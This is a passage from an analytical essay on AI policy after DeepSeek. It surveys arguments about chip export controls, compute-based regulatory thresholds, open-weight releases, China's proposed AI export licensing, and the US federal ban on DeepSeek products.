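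Two days later, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued against the control claim. The commentary argues that even before DeepSeek, smugglers sold restricted chips and Chinese companies could use computers abroad, and that DeepSeek exposed a third weakness in the controls, that scarcity makes engineers more efficient. V3's methods only partly support this, since most of its saving seems to have come from a design that predates the controls. Brookings also expected China to end up with both efficient algorithms and its own leading chips. But if scarcity makes engineers efficient, plentiful chips should make them less so, and American companies can read DeepSeek's papers in the meantime.

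Tobias Feakin used the strongest language, writing in *DeepSeek's Disruption*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that DeepSeek "decouples AI from the concept of chip supremacy". Yet he also thought the United States might have to extend its export controls to less advanced chips. That advice makes sense only if computing power still matters and DeepSeek merely lowered the amount a competitor needs. The H800 also did the job about as well as an H100 would have, so V3 was not built on weak hardware.

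### Laws that count operations

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, by the Oxford researcher Nicholas Caputo, considers regulation rather than export controls. Regulation was easy while companies improved their models mainly by making pretraining bigger. Regulators could watch the few companies that bought enough chips and use scaling laws to estimate how capable the next model would be. Reasoning models weaken this approach because much of their improvement comes after pretraining.

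The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. R1 took less than half of that, even including V3's pretraining, so the presumption would not cover it. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Caputo suspects officials assumed a few familiar companies would build every model that mattered, which would make such decisions easy.

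His evidence that pretraining was reaching a limit is weaker. It consists largely of press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest big runs, and warnings that developers would run out of text. He cites an estimate that the world has 300 trillion tokens of text, of which leading models used about 15 trillion. Developers usually enlarge the model in step with the text, so using 20 times as much text would take about 400 times the compute. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, developers would reach that level in 3.7 years. Much of the remaining text is probably poor, so the useful part could run out sooner.

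Pretraining kept growing. By October 2026, Huxiu estimated that the leading non-Chinese models had 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion. The leading developers are spending more on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the claim that frontier AI depends on scale has held up better than Caputo expected. His criticism of the laws still applies, because a threshold on total training compute misses a follower that needs little compute.

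In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center in Virginia, calculates that better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut the cost of an expensive capability about tenfold in 12 months. A fixed threshold therefore catches smaller and smaller companies. Reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier also fell below several existing thresholds. Ball proposes private governance as a way round these problems.

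Ball would regulate companies instead of models. Under his proposal, the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. He wants several of these bodies to compete, with safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering their standards.

He accepts the scale claim and builds on it, arguing that new capabilities tend to appear first at a few companies. Watching those companies therefore gives governments a "preview" of what many more people, including hostile ones, will soon have. The measured lag is four to eight months, so the preview is short.

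Ball's scheme does less about the followers, because a company in Hangzhou that gives its models away probably has little use for protection in American courts. Ball admits that developers who publish weights often cannot monitor how people use them and cannot stop anyone from removing the safeguards, and he says the solution is unclear. He thinks the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweigh the added risk for now, but that this could change with the next generation.

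### Preparing for spread

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, the fullest case for planning around diffusion. They expect AI to transform economies over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when its abilities improve quickly. They reject nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may build or obtain powerful models, because the knowledge is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and states and rich organisations can easily pay for it. They argue that enforcing such limits would take extraordinary international cooperation, and that trying to do so would leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

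Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, strengthening defences that work no matter whose model an attacker uses. For instance, email filters and browser warnings can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or any AI model wrote it. This argument contradicts both the follower claim and the control claim. It relies on a general fall in costs, so it would hold even if DeepSeek had never existed.

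The cost argument is stronger for models behind the frontier than for models at it. Few states could easily pay for data centres on the scale that American companies were building by 2026. Email fraud is also a favourable example, because filters for it already existed. It is harder to imagine a filter for biological weapons, which are Barnett and Scher's main worry about diffusion.

### Danger and usefulness without the frontier

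Two 2026 papers question whether frontier compute matters as much as policymakers suppose. One of them, Gupta and Reddie's *The LLM Mirage*, disputes the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it. It notes that DeepSeek and Tencent trained strong models on chips that complied with export rules. It also describes small military systems, such as the models with only millions of parameters that Ukraine runs on Nvidia Jetson boards, which are about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Another example is Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a model to identify radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

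The DeepSeek example is weaker than the military ones because the H800 complied with export rules only until October 2023. The small systems are good evidence that limits on large training runs miss some weapons, as Sastry and colleagues had conceded for specialised AI. Hacking is different because, in CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many challenges as V4 Pro. The stronger general model could therefore do harmful things that the cheaper one could not.

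Gupta and Reddie's best argument may be the political one, that the US government never settled what it meant by the "weaponisation" of AI, so nobody could say what evidence would justify loosening the rules. Concentrated compute gives a government control only while the government wants to use it. When Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Framework, it cited burdens on industry and diplomacy and did not discuss which misuses the rule had been meant to stop.

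Mark Baciak and two co-authors wrote *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, which declares the premise invalid. They argue that institutions are often better off with smaller models, and they score how well a system suits an institution with a weighted sum:

F = w_C × C + w_T × T + w_A × A + w_S × S

C is capability, T is trust, A is affordability and S is compliance with local rules, such as those on where data may go. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. Capability grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.076, so a model ten times larger is about 19 per cent more capable. If a bank gives capability a weight of 0.20 and trust a weight of 0.35, a larger model that raises C from 0.70 to 0.83 adds 0.026 to the weighted sum. A fall in T of about 0.075 would cancel that gain.

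The paper presents the result as a proof, but the result follows from the assumption that trust falls as models grow. Baciak and his co-authors argue that larger models are harder to audit and leave the full measurements to later work. Even if they are right, the formula is about which model a bank should use. Capability still rises with size in the formula, so it is compatible with the scale claim.

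| Text | Claims it denies | Main evidence | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart | Follower, and doubts control | V3's cost and quality | Going past the frontier may need massive compute |
| Brookings | Control | Efficient methods under scarcity | Compute plus good algorithms is a strong combination |
| RUSI | Follower and control | V3's low computing needs | The United States keeps an edge in research |
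| *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* | Scale, for future pretraining, and so control | Disappointing runs and reasoning models | Scale had driven progress until then |
| Ball | Follower, and control beyond the frontier | Yearly fall in costs | New capabilities appear first at a few firms |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Follower and control | Widespread knowledge and falling costs | Frontier training is expensive |
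| Gupta and Reddie | Control | Compliant chips and small military models | Scale goes with some kinds of performance |
| *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* | All, in its wording | R1's cost and the market's reaction | Capability rises with size |

Almost nobody in the table directly denies the holder claim, that only a few Western companies and states have the compute frontier AI needs. These writers mostly argue that a developer needs less of it. DeepSeek's stock of chips is better evidence against the holder claim than its efficiency is, because a Chinese company already owned enough to get close to the frontier. But that stock also weakens the efficiency argument, since DeepSeek's success then shows little about what developers with few chips can do.

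### What a download leaves out

Advocates of open weights can make the simpler argument that others don't have to match DeepSeek's compute if DeepSeek gives them the finished model. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "a profound gift to the world" in a post that Brookings quotes. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists benefits of open weights for businesses, including control over their data and running costs and the freedom to adapt a model to their own tasks.

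Publishing a model's weights does not give others the means to train its successor. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that Chinese developers publish weights but keep their training data and code. Anyone with V3-Base and some rented chips could attempt something like R1, but to get a model like V4, they had to wait for DeepSeek to publish it or pay for the pretraining themselves.

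Running a model for many people takes chips as well. Cunningham's estimate implies that each of DeepSeek's Huawei chips can handle roughly 200 to 300 million tokens a day with V4 Pro. A service with 10 million users, each using 100,000 tokens a day with a coding assistant, would need 3,300 to 5,200 of those chips. A small team needs only about ten H800s to hold a private copy of the model in compressed form. Open weights therefore spread the ability to use a model to small groups, including criminal ones, much more evenly than the ability to run a national service.

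### Two governments and open models

Open models also depend on a few companies' willingness to keep publishing and on what their governments allow. In October 2026, Beijing and Washington both took steps that affect this.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. For large models, according to ChinaTalk, a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

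- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety, usage or training efficiency.

*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, ties the parameter test to models trained on "important data", meaning data that could harm national security or the economy if leaked. ChinaTalk and Shivam both describe the parameter test as separate.

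Nobody currently meets the first test, because the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. According to ChinaTalk, the parameter count suits Chinese models better, because a mixture-of-experts model can be very large and still take little compute to train. Four Chinese models exceed two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. DeepSeek has no model that large, as V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the third test is vague and could cover a DeepSeek model of any size.

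The draft controls would restrict open releases only lightly. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reprints the Commerce Ministry's answers to journalists. Technology that companies have already made public would stay outside the controls, and new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and paid connections to the developer's servers. Exporters must already register before they transfer listed technologies. According to a state broadcaster cited in the same report, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases within a week.

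*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, cautions that the ministry has not published all the details of these concessions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to release their largest models before the rules are final.

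Some developers have become more careful. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without its weights, while Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their models. The proposed ban may not explain Alibaba's choice, because the company had also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025.

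The American measure is a purchasing rule. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. The order dates from 24 July, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), and appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October. It also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and many federal contractors must report any covered products they find in their government work within three business days. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) adds that the order excludes national security systems and that agencies can request exceptions.

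The department's main worry is that DeepSeek stores users' data on servers in China, where the state can demand it. An agency that ran the open weights on its own computers would send DeepSeek no data, but the order would still forbid this. The department's other concern, that the models might contain malware or security flaws, could apply to a downloaded copy. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of the privacy concerns would also apply to other Chinese models and American ones.

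American companies and individuals can still download DeepSeek's models. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that the Commerce Department, the Navy and several states had already restricted it on their own devices. Huxiu expects the order to cost DeepSeek almost no direct revenue, since it had no US government customers. The larger effect may be that software companies selling to the government will avoid building on DeepSeek at all.

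Closed models give foreigners no more security. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction. By contrast, nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 used the same 10^26 threshold as China's draft, but Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) notes that the framework applied only to closed weights.

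### Whether near the frontier is near enough

Advocates of diffusion can accept that a few companies lead but deny that this keeps anyone safe, because a criminal may not need the best model. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, though no DeepSeek model led the main indexes. Open models also match each new generation of capability within months, so restricting the leaders only delays the problem.

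The CrowdStrike case also counts against open release, because a developer can cut off an abusive customer of a closed service but not someone who runs a downloaded copy. Whether an older model is "good enough" for an attacker depends on the target, since a defender with a stronger model may find and fix a flaw before the attacker can exploit it.

A delay of a few months can be useful if someone uses it to prepare defences. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Z.ai, a follower, reviewed GLM-5.3 for security and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing its weights in August 2026. Both are examples of the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want, and both depended on a developer choosing to delay. Heim also wanted chip controls to provide time for defences, so he disagrees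 with this camp mainly about whether the extra time justifies the controls. Software companies can often repair a flaw within months, but preparing hospitals and vaccine factories for an engineered disease would take years.

### What these writers believed before R1

Most of these writers seem never to have believed the premise they say DeepSeek refuted. Ball published an essay on the decline of compute thresholds in October 2024, three months before R1. Kapoor led a 2024 paper on the risks and benefits of open models, which Ball cites. The Brookings commentary attributes the belief that massive compute is necessary to American companies and policymakers, and two of its three objections to the controls predate DeepSeek. Rinehart comes closer to having changed his mind, since he says he had become less certain the controls could slow China. But he says his views on China began to shift in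 2018, so R1 was at most the latest step in that shift.

Caputo is the clearest exception. He writes that scale had been the main driver of progress for several years, and he changed his forecast because of what he saw as new evidence about pretraining.

Ball deserves some credit for publishing his view before the evidence arrived, and holding it early doesn't make it wrong. But it does mean that the number of commentators who declared the premise dead in 2025 is a poor measure of how strong the new evidence was. Pilz and colleagues and PauseAI, who were not arguing for diffusion, had also written about falling costs before R1.
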